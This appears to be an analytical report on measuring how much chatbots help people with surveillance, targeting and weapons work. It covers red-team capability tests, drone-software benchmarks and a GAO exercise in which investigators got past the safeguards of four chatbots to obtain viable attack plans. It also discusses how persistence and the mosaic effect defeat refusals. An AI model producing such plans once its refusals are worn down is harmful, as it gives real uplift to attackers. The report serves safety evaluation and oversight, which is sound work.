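A capability test estimates m and a compliance test estimates c, but p₀, the chance of success without the chatbot, has to be estimated separately. If m is 80 per cent and c is one half, an amateur who would otherwise succeed 10 per cent of the time gains 35 percentage points. A trained service that would otherwise succeed 75 per cent of the time gains 2.5 percentage points from the same chatbot. The formula leaves out what a skilled person and a model can do together, so it probably understates the service's gain.

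### Linking accounts and locating people

On 10 September 2026, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team published tests of how well AI models can find people and write software for weapons. The team tested four Claude models (Sonnet 5, Opus 5, Mythos 5 and the earlier Mythos Preview) and Moonshot's open-weight model Kimi K3. One test also included GLM 5.2, another Chinese open-weight model.

In the first test, models had to work out which accounts on different social media platforms belonged to the same person. The team had a model write the posts, so no real people were involved. It built 200 tasks around two imaginary protest movements, one in Mexico City and one in Kolkata, and made some harder by adding accounts and reducing the evidence that connected them. The models also had to sort the people behind the accounts by how much they would interest an investigator, from targets and their close associates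 to bystanders.

Mythos Preview did best at both linking accounts and sorting people. Kimi K3 nearly matched the leading models at linking accounts in the easy and medium tasks, but fell behind when the posts contained more irrelevant material and the people took more care to hide. The models' scores for sorting people were closer together. Kimi K3 was level with Mythos 5 and Opus 5, and Sonnet 5 came last.

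The team scored both jobs by F1, which combines precision (the share of the model's answers that are right) with recall (the share of the right answers that it finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If 16 true links exist and a model reports ten, of which eight are right, its precision is 80 per cent, its recall is 50 per cent and its F1 is about 0.62. A model with 50 per cent precision and 80 per cent recall gets the same F1, although half the links it reports join the accounts of two different people. An intelligence service with staff to check every link might prefer the second model because it misses fewer true links, but that model is much worse for a bystander who resembles a target.

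False links would also be a bigger problem outside the test. A hundred accounts can form 4,950 pairs, while 10,000 can form about 50 million, so an error rate that hardly matters in a small sample could produce more false leads in a large one than an investigator could check. Anthropic warns that the invented posts contain repetitive and unnatural phrasing, and treats the results as a comparison between models rather than a measure of their performance on real data.

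The difference in speed is easier to interpret. A mid-sized task contained about 37,000 words, which the team estimates would take an analyst two and a half hours just to read. Mythos Preview produced a complete assessment in about 11 minutes. But the team didn't time an analyst, and the 11 minutes don't include any checking by a person. As with the Maravian report, a user who needed a reliable answer would have to spend some of the time saved on checking it.

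For photographs, the team used 6,000 pictures with known locations from the photo-sharing site Flickr. It hid the locations and gave the models no search engine or other tools. The models scored similarly on a separate set of pictures from after the models' training data ended, so memory of the original photographs probably does not explain the scores.

Another test used Twitter posts from 2010. The models read one week of posts by each of 1,697 people and used a search engine to help estimate where each person lived. The team blocked searches that might have led directly to the dataset. When the team gave the models only a list of pseudonyms, without any posts, no model did better than always answering "New York City", which suggests that the models had not memorised the answers.

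| Result | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs: median error | 37 km | 47 km | 181 km | 384 km | 385 km |
| Photographs: placed within 1 km | 23.7% | 23.1% | 18.0% | 9.9% | 16.7% |
| Posts: median error | 20.1 km | 20.9 km | 21.7 km | 31.3 km | 26.4 km |

GLM 5.2 had a median error of 31 km on the posts. Always answering "New York City", where many of the users lived, gave a median error of 727 km.

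The photograph test is the only one in the set with human scores. The team took these from figures that Haas and colleagues published in 2024 on competitive players of GeoGuessr, an online game in which players work out where a street scene is. It did not test people on the same pictures the models saw. The median error was 151 km for the top division, which is about one player in 10,000, 174 km for the next division in the comparison, and 1,714 km for a more ordinary one. Both Mythos models beat all three divisions, and Anthropic concludes that the best models are approaching superhuman ability at locating outdoor photographs.

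The comparison is suggestive but loose. The players saw different scenes and could look around them, which should have helped, while each model had a single still picture. But a holiday photo may be easier to place than a random stretch of road, because people tend to photograph notable places. The team had also removed pictures that nobody could locate, such as extreme close-ups. Good GeoGuessr players also differ from intelligence analysts, who would have maps, search tools and as much time as the case deserved.

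Even the best model was more than a kilometre out on three-quarters of the photographs. An error of 37 km is impressive for a picture that could come from anywhere on Earth, but it is too large to identify a building to watch. Some of the mistakes were also plausible enough to mislead. Mythos 5 correctly placed a pub called the Stags Head in Cape Town, but a better-known pub of that name in New Zealand misled Sonnet 5 and Opus 5, which chose Wellington and Melbourne respectively.

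The Twitter results were less dramatic. At least one of the six models reliably placed 135 people, or 8 per cent, within a kilometre of their estimated homes. Of these, 95 had mentioned revealing details such as a street, a named venue or a university hall. A patient human reader would probably have found many of them too, so the gain over public sources is mostly that a model can process thousands of people's posts without fatigue. Another 17 had given only indirect clues, such as dialect and local events, and the team attributed the remaining 23 mostly to luck.

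The team suspects that the models would do better with fewer restrictions, because the test limited their searches and didn't let them build up a file on each person over several rounds. The models often tried to identify the anonymous users anyway. In one case, this led both Mythos models to the right metropolitan area for a user's family, but their final answers were about 90 km from the user's home.

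### Software for simulated drones

In the weapons tests, the models wrote flight software for a small simulated drone. After each flight, a model received the kind of data an engineer would get from a real flight and could revise its program before flying again. Most tests allowed 12 flights per attempt. The conditions changed slightly each time, so a program that worked once by luck would not keep working.

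In one test, the software had to steer the drone into a vehicle that the team had marked at the start. In another, the drone had to drop a load as close as possible to a target, and a flight counted as a success if the typical miss was within five metres. The table gives the share of flights that succeeded.

| Task | Opus 5 | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 | Kimi K3 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
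| Reach a parked, conspicuous vehicle | 80% | 70% | 53% | 15% | 5% |
| Reach a vehicle moving at road speed | 47% | 20% | 17% | 1.6% | 0% |
| Reach a vehicle, all nine settings | 20% | 13% | 10% | 1.6% | 0.7% |
| Drop on a marked, stationary target | nearly all | 92% | nearly all | 83% | 92% |
| Drop on a slowly moving target | 76% | 77% | 69% | 53% | a minority |
| Drop on a weaving target in gusty wind | 28% | 4% | 7% | almost none | almost none |

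All the models did much worse as conditions became more realistic. When the vehicle had little contrast with its surroundings, only Opus 5 ever reached it, on 8 per cent of flights. No model could reliably reach a vehicle that was camouflaged, evading the drone or surrounded by decoys.

The third weapons test covered navigation when the satellite signal might be missing or false. With an accurate signal, every model except Sonnet 5 could fly the route and usually stopped within a metre or two of the destination. When the signal was lost near the end, Opus 5 finished within five metres on about a third of its flights, and the Mythos models typically ended just under 30 metres away. Kimi K3 and Sonnet 5 kept using the bad signal and missed by more than 100 metres. When a false signal drifted slowly, nearly all the models' attempts failed, and none succeeded in the hardest setting.

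Small differences in these tables shouldn't be taken too seriously. Each figure for reaching a vehicle in a single setting comes from 60 flights, but those flights belong to only five attempts, and a bad early decision in one attempt could spoil all 12 of its flights. The gap between 80 and 5 per cent is almost certainly not due to chance, but the gap between 80 and 70 per cent may well be.

The figures for reaching a vehicle also include the early flights, when a model was still finding its mistakes. A group with time to keep testing would care more about how well the final program worked, which could be considerably better than the average. The navigation test avoids this problem by scoring only five extra flights after the 12 practice ones.

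Opus 5 led partly because of how it worked. It made smaller changes between flights than Mythos Preview did, and it was the only model that wrote its own rough simulation to try out a program before using up a flight. A human engineer could easily suggest the same habits to a weaker model, so the gap between models may be smaller when engineers use them than when the models work alone.

### Do models now replace scarce experts?

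Anthropic concludes that models can now do some military and intelligence tasks that previously only scarce, highly trained people could do. The photograph test supports this best, since the strongest models beat excellent human players by a wide margin, though the models and the humans were tested on different pictures. The reading speeds also give some support, at least for the volume of work one analyst can get through.

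The weapons tests support the claim less well because no human engineer attempted them. Writing this kind of software has required specialists, but a reader cannot tell whether succeeding on 80 per cent of simulated flights against a parked car takes an expert's skill or whether a good student could do it in an afternoon. The team could have found out by paying a few engineers of differing skill to do the tasks under the same rules.

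The simulations were easier than reality in some respects and harder in others. The graphics were simple, and the team pointed out the vehicle to the model at the start. But the drone had only one modest camera, and an object that blends into a simulated landscape can be harder to see than a real one. Some military drones also carry ready-made equipment that does part of the work that was hardest for the models. Whether a model could do that part would matter less to a group that already has this equipment.

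The models also had no internet access, no library of finished solutions and no person to study the flight data. Anthropic therefore regards the scores as a minimum, and says that a human partner could fix many of the mistakes that held the weaker models back. This is reasonable for software but less convincing for a whole weapon, since Anthropic accepts that nothing replaces testing on real hardware.

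Anthropic says the simulations are still worth taking seriously because its investigators have caught real people using Claude for similar work, and because the tests separate strong models from weak ones. The first reason is better, since a test can separate strong models from weak ones without showing that the strong ones can do the real work.

The evidence of a trend is also limited. Anthropic describes consistent progress, but nearly all the scores come from models released within a few months of one another, and Mythos Preview beat the later Mythos 5 at locating photographs and reaching vehicles. The models' ranking also varies by task. Opus 5 led most of the drone tests, but its typical error in locating a photograph was nearly five times that of Mythos Preview, so an assessor can't use a model's result on one task to predict its result on another.

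Much also goes unchecked when a developer tests its own models. Anthropic chose the tasks, wrote the instructions, built the simulations and marked the results. It published no scores for ChatGPT, Gemini or Grok, so its claim that closed models can help people locate targets is based only on tests of its own models. Kimi K3 used the search engine for only 57 per cent of the Twitter users, while the Claude models used it for more than 99 per cent. An outside tester might have found that different instructions made Kimi search more often and score better.

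Anthropic also has interests at stake. Moonshot is a competitor, and Anthropic uses the results to argue for research into the safety of open-weight models and for protecting democracies' lead in computer chips. But the tests also show that Anthropic's own products are the most capable at dangerous work, which is awkward for a seller to publish, although it also advertises how good they are. These interests don't make the scores wrong, but an assessor should give the scores more weight once someone outside the company has repeated the tests, preferably with other developers' models and with human experts doing the same tasks.

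### Drone-Bench and the step to hardware

Anthropic partly answered these objections in a joint project with Andon Labs, a firm that had worked with it on earlier experiments in which AI ran a shop and operated a robot. Andon Labs built a test called Drone-Bench and ran it on 15 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. It did not give Anthropic access to the test, so Anthropic could not train its models to pass it, even by accident.

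The goal was to have a model control a small drone in an office, find a particular person and follow them. This ability could help in searching for disaster survivors or in unlawful surveillance. Andon Labs divided the job into five parts: mapping the rooms, working out where the drone was, flying between rooms, recognising the person and following them. It reproduced each part in software so it could test models many times without setting up real flights.

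Andon Labs staff, who know AI well but are not full-time roboticists, wrote a solution to each part with the help of coding agents. A model passed if it equalled or beat their solution. Because this baseline already includes AI, Drone-Bench can show whether a model still needs a competent human partner, but not how much AI adds to what people could do without it.

Newer models got steadily further on every part. The best, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, passed four of the five parts but reached only about 47 per cent of the baseline on mapping. Because the 15 models go back to GPT-4o, these results are much better evidence of a trend than the September scores.

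When the researchers put Fable 5 in charge of a real drone, it recognised and followed a person noticeably better than the human team's solution. But it could not get from one room to another, because its map was faulty. It misjudged where it was and flew the drone into a wall it had taken for a doorway. It therefore failed the whole job despite scoring four out of five, though Anthropic is probably right that the job will suddenly become possible once a model can make an accurate map.

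The test's result also depended on whether an assessor counted the best run or the average one. Over ten runs, models matched the human team at least once on four parts of the job, but Fable 5's average matched the team on only three. Anthropic estimates that models' consistent performance lags about six months behind their best.

Repeated attempts explain part of this gap. If each run succeeds with probability q, and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one success in k runs is:

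1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

A model that succeeds in one run out of five has an 89 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten runs. The best run is the right measure for someone who can test privately and keep the program that works, but the average matters more to someone who has one drone and can only try once.

Drone-Bench's test conditions were very different from a battlefield. The drone flew slowly through one office with only a few people in it, and nobody tried to hide from it or interfere with it. Anthropic acknowledges that judging operational use would take more varied and realistic experiments. The failure on the real drone is still useful because it shows that an error in one part of the software can disrupt parts that work well by themselves.

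### The GAO's covert test

In spring 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out investigations for Congress, tested whether ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok would help plan attacks inside the United States. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, dated 16 October and released on 18 November, investigators posing as ordinary users used two of the chatbots to plan a bombing meant to cause mass casualties and the other two to plan an attack on the electricity grid. Every chatbot's safeguards responded at some point, for instance with a refusal, but the investigators got past them and had a plan from each chatbot in less than 12 hours.

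The GAO did not disclose its prompts or which chatbot produced which plan. It checked the plans through research, site visits and interviews with experts, and found them largely viable. According to Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours*, Kevin Walsh, who directs the GAO's information technology audits, said a bomb squad commander had confirmed that one of the devices would detonate.

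The chatbots also made mistakes. CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* (2026) mentions misplaced roads and high walls that would have blocked the view of a target. One plan gave the wrong date for an event, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026). The GAO judged whether the information could help someone plan an attack, not whether the attack would succeed, and for safety reasons it did not test every instruction.

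The safeguards failed in all four cases, which shows that a determined and capable person could get past them on all the most widely used American chatbots that spring. The tests don't show how often an ordinary user would succeed, or which company's safeguards were weakest. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that the GAO agreed with Anthropic that there were too few trials for statistical significance or for comparisons between the companies.

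According to a GAO passage quoted by CBS News, the details in the plans "were not novel" and many were on the internet, but work that could have taken weeks or months took hours. The GAO added that chatbots could suggest ideas that would not readily have turned up in basic research.

But the GAO had no group of investigators working without a chatbot. It measured t₁, the time with the chatbot, and only estimated t₀, the time without it. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports that Anthropic objected to this. According to IBTimes UK, the GAO replied that a controlled comparison would be useful, but that measuring any gain in speed was outside the scope of its work. The estimate may be right, and weeks of work does not sound absurd for an amateur, but the test did not establish it.

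It is also unclear how much of each plan came from the chatbot. The investigators combined its answers with other sources and their own experience, and OpenAI complained that the GAO did not consistently separate these. Professional investigators may know which answers to pursue and which to discard, in which case an untrained attacker might have taken longer or ended up with a worse plan.

The companies mainly replied that their products had improved. The GAO had tested Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026). An OpenAI spokesperson quoted in Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings* (2026) said that the tests had taken place months earlier on an older version of ChatGPT and that the company had considerably improved safety since. Google also said that the GAO had tested earlier models. Anthropic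 described protections it had added since the tests, and SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok, said it had improved every layer of its technology.

OpenAI offered some evidence by rerunning the requests behind 325 of the responses on its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, which generally refused more often or gave safer alternatives. The GAO did not verify the results. Repeating old requests is also an easier test than facing a new investigator, who would change approach when the old one stopped working. The companies' reply is a good reason to run the test again, but not to assume that the newer versions would pass. Any public audit will describe an older version by the time it appears, and the versions tested here were the ones people were using in the spring.

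### Counting refusals

The exchange between the GAO and the companies also shows that refusal rates can be misleading. Walsh said that one company had reviewed more than 300 of the GAO's prompts and found that about a third of the answers were harmless, a third were refusals and a third steered the user towards something safer. FedScoop reports that OpenAI identified three responses that fell short of its policies. The GAO still obtained its plans, even though the chatbots behaved properly nearly all the time by the companies' own count.

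Persistence is part of the explanation, and the formula for repeated attempts applies here too. If a chatbot wrongly answers one harmful request in 100, someone who makes 300 such requests has about a 95 per cent chance of getting at least one answer, assuming the requests are independent. Real requests aren't, so the exact figure means little, but a chatbot that refuses 99 per cent of harmful requests can still fail against almost anyone who keeps trying. Harmless answers can also add up to a harmful plan, as in the mosaic effect, and counting individual responses would not show this.

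The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, and the broadcaster CNN tested ten chatbots in November and December 2025. Researchers posed as 13-year-old boys and tried 18 scenarios, including school shootings and political assassinations. Eight of the ten chatbots helped in more than half of their responses, according to GMA Network's *'Happy (and safe) shooting!'*. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reports that Claude and Snapchat's My AI mostly refused, and that only Claude reliably discouraged the supposed attackers.

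Claude therefore did well in that test and failed the GAO's a few months later. The results are compatible because the first test measures how a chatbot usually responds, while the GAO's measures whether a persistent adult can eventually get what he wants. The first result is more useful for assessing the risk from impulsive teenagers, but the GAO's is far more relevant to a foreign intelligence service, whose staff can spend all week on the problem.

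Neither test provides much evidence about espionage, though, because both used requests for plainly criminal violence, which a developer can train a chatbot to recognise. Requests for intelligence work usually look ordinary, so c is probably close to 1 for them, even if the chatbot refuses to help build a bomb.

### What an assessor can infer from a score or a refusal

A high score on a capability test shows that the model can do the task under test conditions. How much uplift the model provides depends on what limits the actor using it. A model that scores well on flight software would help an armed group with drones but no programmer more than an air force with a thousand engineers.

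The score also matters more if the model is open-weight, because the user can try as often as they like. Kimi K3 scored well below the best Claude models on most of these tasks. But an intelligence service that Anthropic has banned can still use Kimi K3, so Kimi K3's scores may be a better guide than Claude's to what that service could soon do.

A low score can make a model look safer than it is. The model may have failed because the test gave it too few attempts or poor tools, or because it had no human partner to point out a simple mistake. A skilled user could also get useful help with parts of a task that the model cannot complete alone. A low score is more reassuring if the testers tried hard to get the model to succeed, gave it the tools a real user would have, and still saw it fail at a step the user could not do for it. Even then, the score should be reported with the date of the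 test, because if Anthropic's six-month estimate holds, a task that a model completes once in ten runs today may be routine by the middle of next year.

A refusal is evidence about how one version of a chatbot responds to one request. A model that could do the task might give the same refusal as one that couldn't, so a refusal doesn't show that the model lacks the ability. It may discourage a casual user and alert the developer, though the only account suspension that IBTimes UK mentions in the GAO test came after the testing had ended. A user who can turn to an open-weight model instead may lose only a little time.

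## Measuring how much people gain from a chatbot

An uplift trial runs the same task with and without the chatbot, so it measures people's chance of succeeding unaided. Assessors who have only capability and compliance tests have to guess that chance.

No public uplift trial with working intelligence analysts or military planners is known, though governments may have run some privately. For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who run uplift trials. The interviewees discussed 16 trials and did not expect to publish three of them, for commercial or security reasons.

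The nearest published work is about tools rather than the people using them. *AGAMOTTO* (Corbett, 2026) describes a US Army system that helps commanders explore courses of action. It offers early experiments as evidence that the system is feasible, but does not show that officers plan better with it. A review of AI for open-source intelligence, *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), found no paper that tested whether AI support makes decisions faster or more accurate. An assessor therefore has to use evidence from trials in biology, hacking and office work.

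### The steps of an uplift trial

An assessor who wants to measure how much a chatbot would help a foreign service's analysts has to recruit stand-ins, such as retired analysts or graduate students who know the region, because the service's own analysts won't volunteer. Paskov and colleagues' interviewees described having to use stand-ins as a basic limit on what a trial can show. One had studied legal work with law students because practising lawyers cost too much. Using stand-ins can make the estimate too high or too low, since a student may know less about intelligence than a serving officer but more about chatbots.

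The assessor then assigns people to the two groups at random. If people could choose, the most motivated and skilled might all pick the chatbot, and the assessor would mistake their talent for the chatbot's effect. In a small trial, chance can still put most of the best people in one group. The assessor can reduce this risk by sorting people into bands by skill and experience with AI, then randomising within each band. Another option is to have everyone do one task with the chatbot and another without it. This needs fewer people, but what they learn from the first task may help them with the second.

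The researcher then decides which tools each group can use. The comparison group might get a search engine and translation software, but keeping it away from chatbots is difficult. One interviewee pointed out that patients in a drug trial usually can't get the drug on their own, whereas anyone with a browser can open a chatbot. Researchers lend participants restricted laptops, block websites, and sometimes offer an amnesty afterwards so that people can admit to cheating. The chatbot can also change. Another interviewee noticed the same model refusing more requests while the team was still designing its experiment. Using a frozen version solves this, if the developer will provide one.

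The task should use the same skills as the real work without doing any harm. This is easier for espionage than for biology, because people can use the same research skills on a harmless subject. The assessor could invent a country and write all the documents. *LLM Augmentations to support Analytical Reasoning over Multiple Documents* (2024) tested models on similar material, using sets of field reports, some relevant and some not, from which an analyst has to piece together a plot. But people can't use a search engine to research an invented country. A historical case gives them real sources to search, though the model's training data may include the outcome. A question about the near future, such as which ferries a real shipyard will deliver in the next six months, avoids both problems if the assessor can wait for the answer.

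Experts then grade the work without knowing who had the chatbot. But participants know whether they had it, and those who expect it to help may try harder or trust it too much.

Before the trial, the assessor writes down what will count as success and how he will analyse the results. He might define a "usable assessment" as one that answers the main question correctly, cites sources that support the answer and arrives within two days. Without a plan, he could measure 20 things and report whichever looked best. If the chatbot had no effect and the 20 measures were independent, there would be about a 64 per cent chance that at least one looked significant at the usual 5 per cent level.

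### Forty analysts in each group

Imagine a trial with 80 analysts, half of whom get a chatbot. Without it, 12 of 40 produce a usable assessment, or 30 per cent. With it, 18 of 40 do, or 45 per cent. The gain is 15 percentage points, but a different 80 people would have given a different figure. The standard error, SE, estimates how much the gain would vary from one such trial to another. With n people in each group:

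SE = √[(p₀ × (1 − p₀) + p₁ × (1 − p₁)) ÷ n] = √[(0.21 + 0.2475) ÷ 40] ≈ 0.107

The 95 per cent confidence interval is the measured gain plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, here about −6 to +36 points. If the assessor repeated the trial many times, about 95 per cent of the resulting intervals would contain the true gain.

This interval includes zero, so the result is not statistically significant. If the chatbot made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about one time in six.

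The trial is too small to distinguish no uplift from a large uplift, so it doesn't show that the chatbot gives none. The best estimate is a gain of 15 points, and a true gain of 30 points would fit the result about as well as a true gain of zero. At the top of the interval, the chatbot would more than double the success rate, from 30 to 66 per cent.

Statisticians call a trial's chance of detecting a real effect its power. If the true success rates were 30 and 45 per cent, a trial of this size would reach significance only about 29 per cent of the time. To raise the power to the customary 80 per cent, the assessor needs:

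n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₀ × (1 − p₀) + p₁ × (1 − p₁)] ÷ D² ≈ 160

The 1.96 corresponds to the 5 per cent significance level and the 0.84 to 80 per cent power. The trial would need about 320 analysts, 160 in each group, whereas the trials Paskov and colleagues discussed had a median of 110 participants. With 320 analysts, the same percentages would give an interval from about +5 to +25 points, and the assessor could reasonably say that the chatbot helped.

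Showing that a chatbot does not help takes even more people. If 30 per cent succeeded in both groups of 160, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference would run from −10 to +10 points. Narrowing it to 5 points either way would take about 645 people per group. An assessor who hopes to show that a chatbot is safe should decide in advance how large a gain would be unacceptable, and then recruit enough people to rule out a gain of that size.

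Few countries could spare that many analysts for an experiment. The assessor can learn more from a smaller group by giving each person several tasks, or by recording scores and working time instead of only whether each person succeeded.

### Novices in a laboratory and at a desk

The largest public laboratory trial of chatbots had low statistical power. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The participants worked alone for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 on five tasks that together model how a laboratory builds a virus from its genetic sequence. A group of 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, while the other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked. Everyone first had four hours of training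 in how to use chatbots, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

The planned measure of success was completing the three core tasks. Four people in the chatbot group completed them (5.2 per cent), as did five in the internet group (6.6 per cent). The ratio of the success rates was 0.79, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have cut the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8 per cent without the models and 40.4 per cent with them. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

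The chatbot group did better on individual tasks, with higher success rates on four of the five. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more people in the chatbot group completed the step. In an unplanned analysis, the researchers combined all five tasks and estimated that a chatbot multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42 (95 per cent interval 0.74 to 2.62), with about an 86 per cent chance of any improvement. An unplanned analysis deserves some suspicion, but this one uses far more of the data than a comparison of four successes with five. The results suggest that the models of mid-2025 probably gave novices modest help, and that a large gain on the average task is unlikely. This trial cannot confirm the UK government's claim, in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, that AI is helping non-experts succeed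 at laboratory work once out of their reach.

Chatbots seem to help novices much more when the whole task is on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Access to several models raised the share of correct answers from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent. They describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is a ratio of odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure). The success rate rose by a factor of about 3.4.

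On three of the four problem sets that allowed a comparison, the novices using the models also outscored experts who had no AI. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so this result is less impressive than it sounds. The models alone often outscored the novices using them, so the novices were probably not getting all the help available.

Hong's participants struggled partly with skills that people learn by watching and doing, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. Intelligence analysis is mostly desk work, so Zhang's result is probably a better guide to how much a beginner in an intelligence office would gain. But Zhang's problems had known answers, while an analyst often has to work without knowing whether the evidence is complete or even genuine.

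### Attack plans and separate limits

A trial with 527 non-experts came closer to military planning because its participants wrote plans instead of answering questions. In it, Gupta and colleagues confirmed material uplift only for radiological weapons.

The study had three groups of participants. The first planned for a day without the model, then revised its plans with the model on a second day. The second planned without the model and didn't revise its plans. The third used the model from the start. Comparing the third group's plans with the other groups' first-day plans shows how much the model helps someone create a plan. Comparing the first group's original and revised plans is meant to show how much the model helps someone improve one. But no group revised its plans without the model, so some of the improvement may have come from the four extra hours of work on the second day.

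A panel of 67 experts graded the plans without knowing which ones the model had helped with. Technical experts judged the science, and people with backgrounds in fields such as intelligence, policing or terrorism research judged whether the plotters could carry out their plan without being caught. Each plan received four to six sets of marks.

Gupta and colleagues then tested four criteria separately, each against its own limit, and would declare overall uplift only if a weapon type exceeded all four limits. To count as material uplift, an improvement had to be statistically significant and at least 10 per cent of the marking scale, both for new plans and for revised ones.

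| Criterion | Limit | Chemical | Biological | Radiological | Nuclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Material uplift over public tools | Significant, and at least 10% of the scale | No | No | Yes | No |
| Instruction as good as an expert teacher's | 10% of cases | 69% | 19% | 68% | 26% |
| Any interactive technical instruction | 70% of cases | 97.8% | 96% | 96% | 97% |
| Estimated chance of success | Success rate of comparable past plots or thefts | Partly exceeded | Not exceeded | Exceeded | Not exceeded |

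Only the criterion in the top row compares people with and without the model, while the other three apply only to plans written with its help. The keyword-based criterion for technical instruction was met almost every time, so it hardly distinguishes one case from another. The last criterion compares experts' opinions of written plans with what happened in real cases, and nobody can check those opinions by carrying out the plans.

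The rule for material uplift is also strict, so a model that greatly helps people start a plan but adds little to a finished one would fail it. For chemical weapons, the graders saw some improvement in the practical side of existing plans, but not enough to meet the rule. In at least one domain, the model had significant but opposite effects on new and revised plans. A trial with intelligence officers should therefore report the two effects separately.

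### Hackers and office staff

Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) ran the trial closest to espionage, a hacking study for the UK's AI Security Institute titled *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*. They asked 157 people to complete three simulated attacks and gave half of the participants AI. Nearly everyone failed the harder attacks with or without it, and most of the estimated gains were not statistically significant. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among people with technical skills. It helped novices most with the opening questions, perhaps by giving them enough knowledge or confidence to continue.

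Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times as fast with AI, compared with 1.4 times for technical participants. These figures weren't statistically significant either, and they count only people who finished. If some weaker novices finished slowly with AI but wouldn't have finished without it, the comparison would understate the gain in speed.

A competition run by the cyber-training company Hack The Box suggests the opposite about skill. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that experienced teams with AI agents were much more productive, while less skilled teams did worse. Of the 1,078 teams, 120 used agents. If teams chose for themselves whether to use agents, the results may partly reflect which teams chose to. An assessor can't say with confidence from these two studies whether beginners or experts gain more.

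Trials with office staff are in some ways more relevant. *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (2025) describes an experiment in which AI improved the quality of answers in a document task by 17 per cent and completion time by 34 per cent. In a data task, it lowered quality by 12 per cent and saved no significant time. An intelligence report can involve both kinds of work, so a single average could hide a gain on documents and a loss on data.

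Researchers can also recruit professionals in large numbers. Harvard D3 (2026), a Harvard research institute, describes a trial in which 758 management consultants did tasks that resembled their daily work. The researchers measured each consultant's performance before assigning anyone to a group, which makes later differences easier to interpret. The trial used GPT-4, so its results are dated, but an intelligence service could copy the method.

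### What carries over to spies and military planners

Almost the same trial design would work for espionage and attacks on foreign militaries. Two of the findings probably apply there too: the gain varies greatly from one task to another, and people often get less out of a model than it could give them. The size of the gain can't be inferred from these trials, because none of them reproduced the conditions in which spies and planners work.

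Analysts are trained, unlike the participants in Gupta's study and both biology trials. A trained analyst has less to learn from a chatbot but can ask it better questions. Only a trial with trained people can show which effect is stronger.

Analysts and planners also work in teams. *The Cybernetic Teammate*, which reports a field experiment in a large organisation, notes that earlier research mostly treated AI as a tool for individuals and left its effects on teamwork largely unexplored. The experiment addresses this gap, which matters for studying intelligence offices. A chatbot may add little if a colleague already reads the language, but it could speed up the whole office if everyone is waiting for one overworked translator. An assessor can test this by randomising whole teams, but the precision of the result then depends mainly on the number of teams, and two hundred people in teams of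 five provide only 40 units to compare.

Most experiments last hours or days, but an intelligence service can spend months on a subject. In that time, its staff would learn what the chatbot does well and build their own tools around it. They might also come to think it less helpful, as people with chatbots did between the second and eighth weeks of Hong's trial. Over the same period, people without chatbots became more convinced that having one would have helped.

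Secrecy limits what an intelligence service can safely type into a chatbot, because the company that runs the chatbot could see any secret file pasted into it, and so might that company's government. A trial that lets people upload everything would therefore overstate the gain for a cautious service. Adding a group that uses an open-weight model on an isolated computer would show how much of the gain remains when no outside company can see the files.

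The greatest difference is that opponents react. If the Maravian shipyards learned of the ministry's interest, they might stop advertising for welders or publish misleading launch dates. A chatbot that read honest notices well might then help the ministry reach the wrong conclusion faster. A military plan faces the same problem, because the other side moves, hides and makes plans of its own. A fixed set of documents can't capture these reactions, but a war game with a second team playing the opponent can. The assessor should also give the opponents a chatbot in some trials, since some of the advantage may disappear when both sides have one.

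### How trials go wrong

Some trials test people who barely know how to use the tool. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees expected AI to give a complete novice little uplift, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of practice. In Hong's trial, some participants hardly used the models, and 40 per cent of the chatbot group never uploaded an image. Heavier users did no better on the one task where the researchers checked this, so more use alone may not be enough. A trial meant to represent a foreign service should include people who have practised on similar tasks, because the service's staff will have done so.

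Results also go out of date quickly. Aguirre and colleagues finished their experiment in January 2026 and published it in May. In June, the same group reported in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) that the models of April 2026 had made hacking abilities far more widely available than those of 2025 had, even to people without special expertise. The earlier trial may have been right about the models it tested, but by the time it was published it was a poor guide to the risk. Repeating a trial means recruiting new people, so it is cheaper to run each new model through the same tasks without human participants and repeat the human trial when the scores rise sharply.

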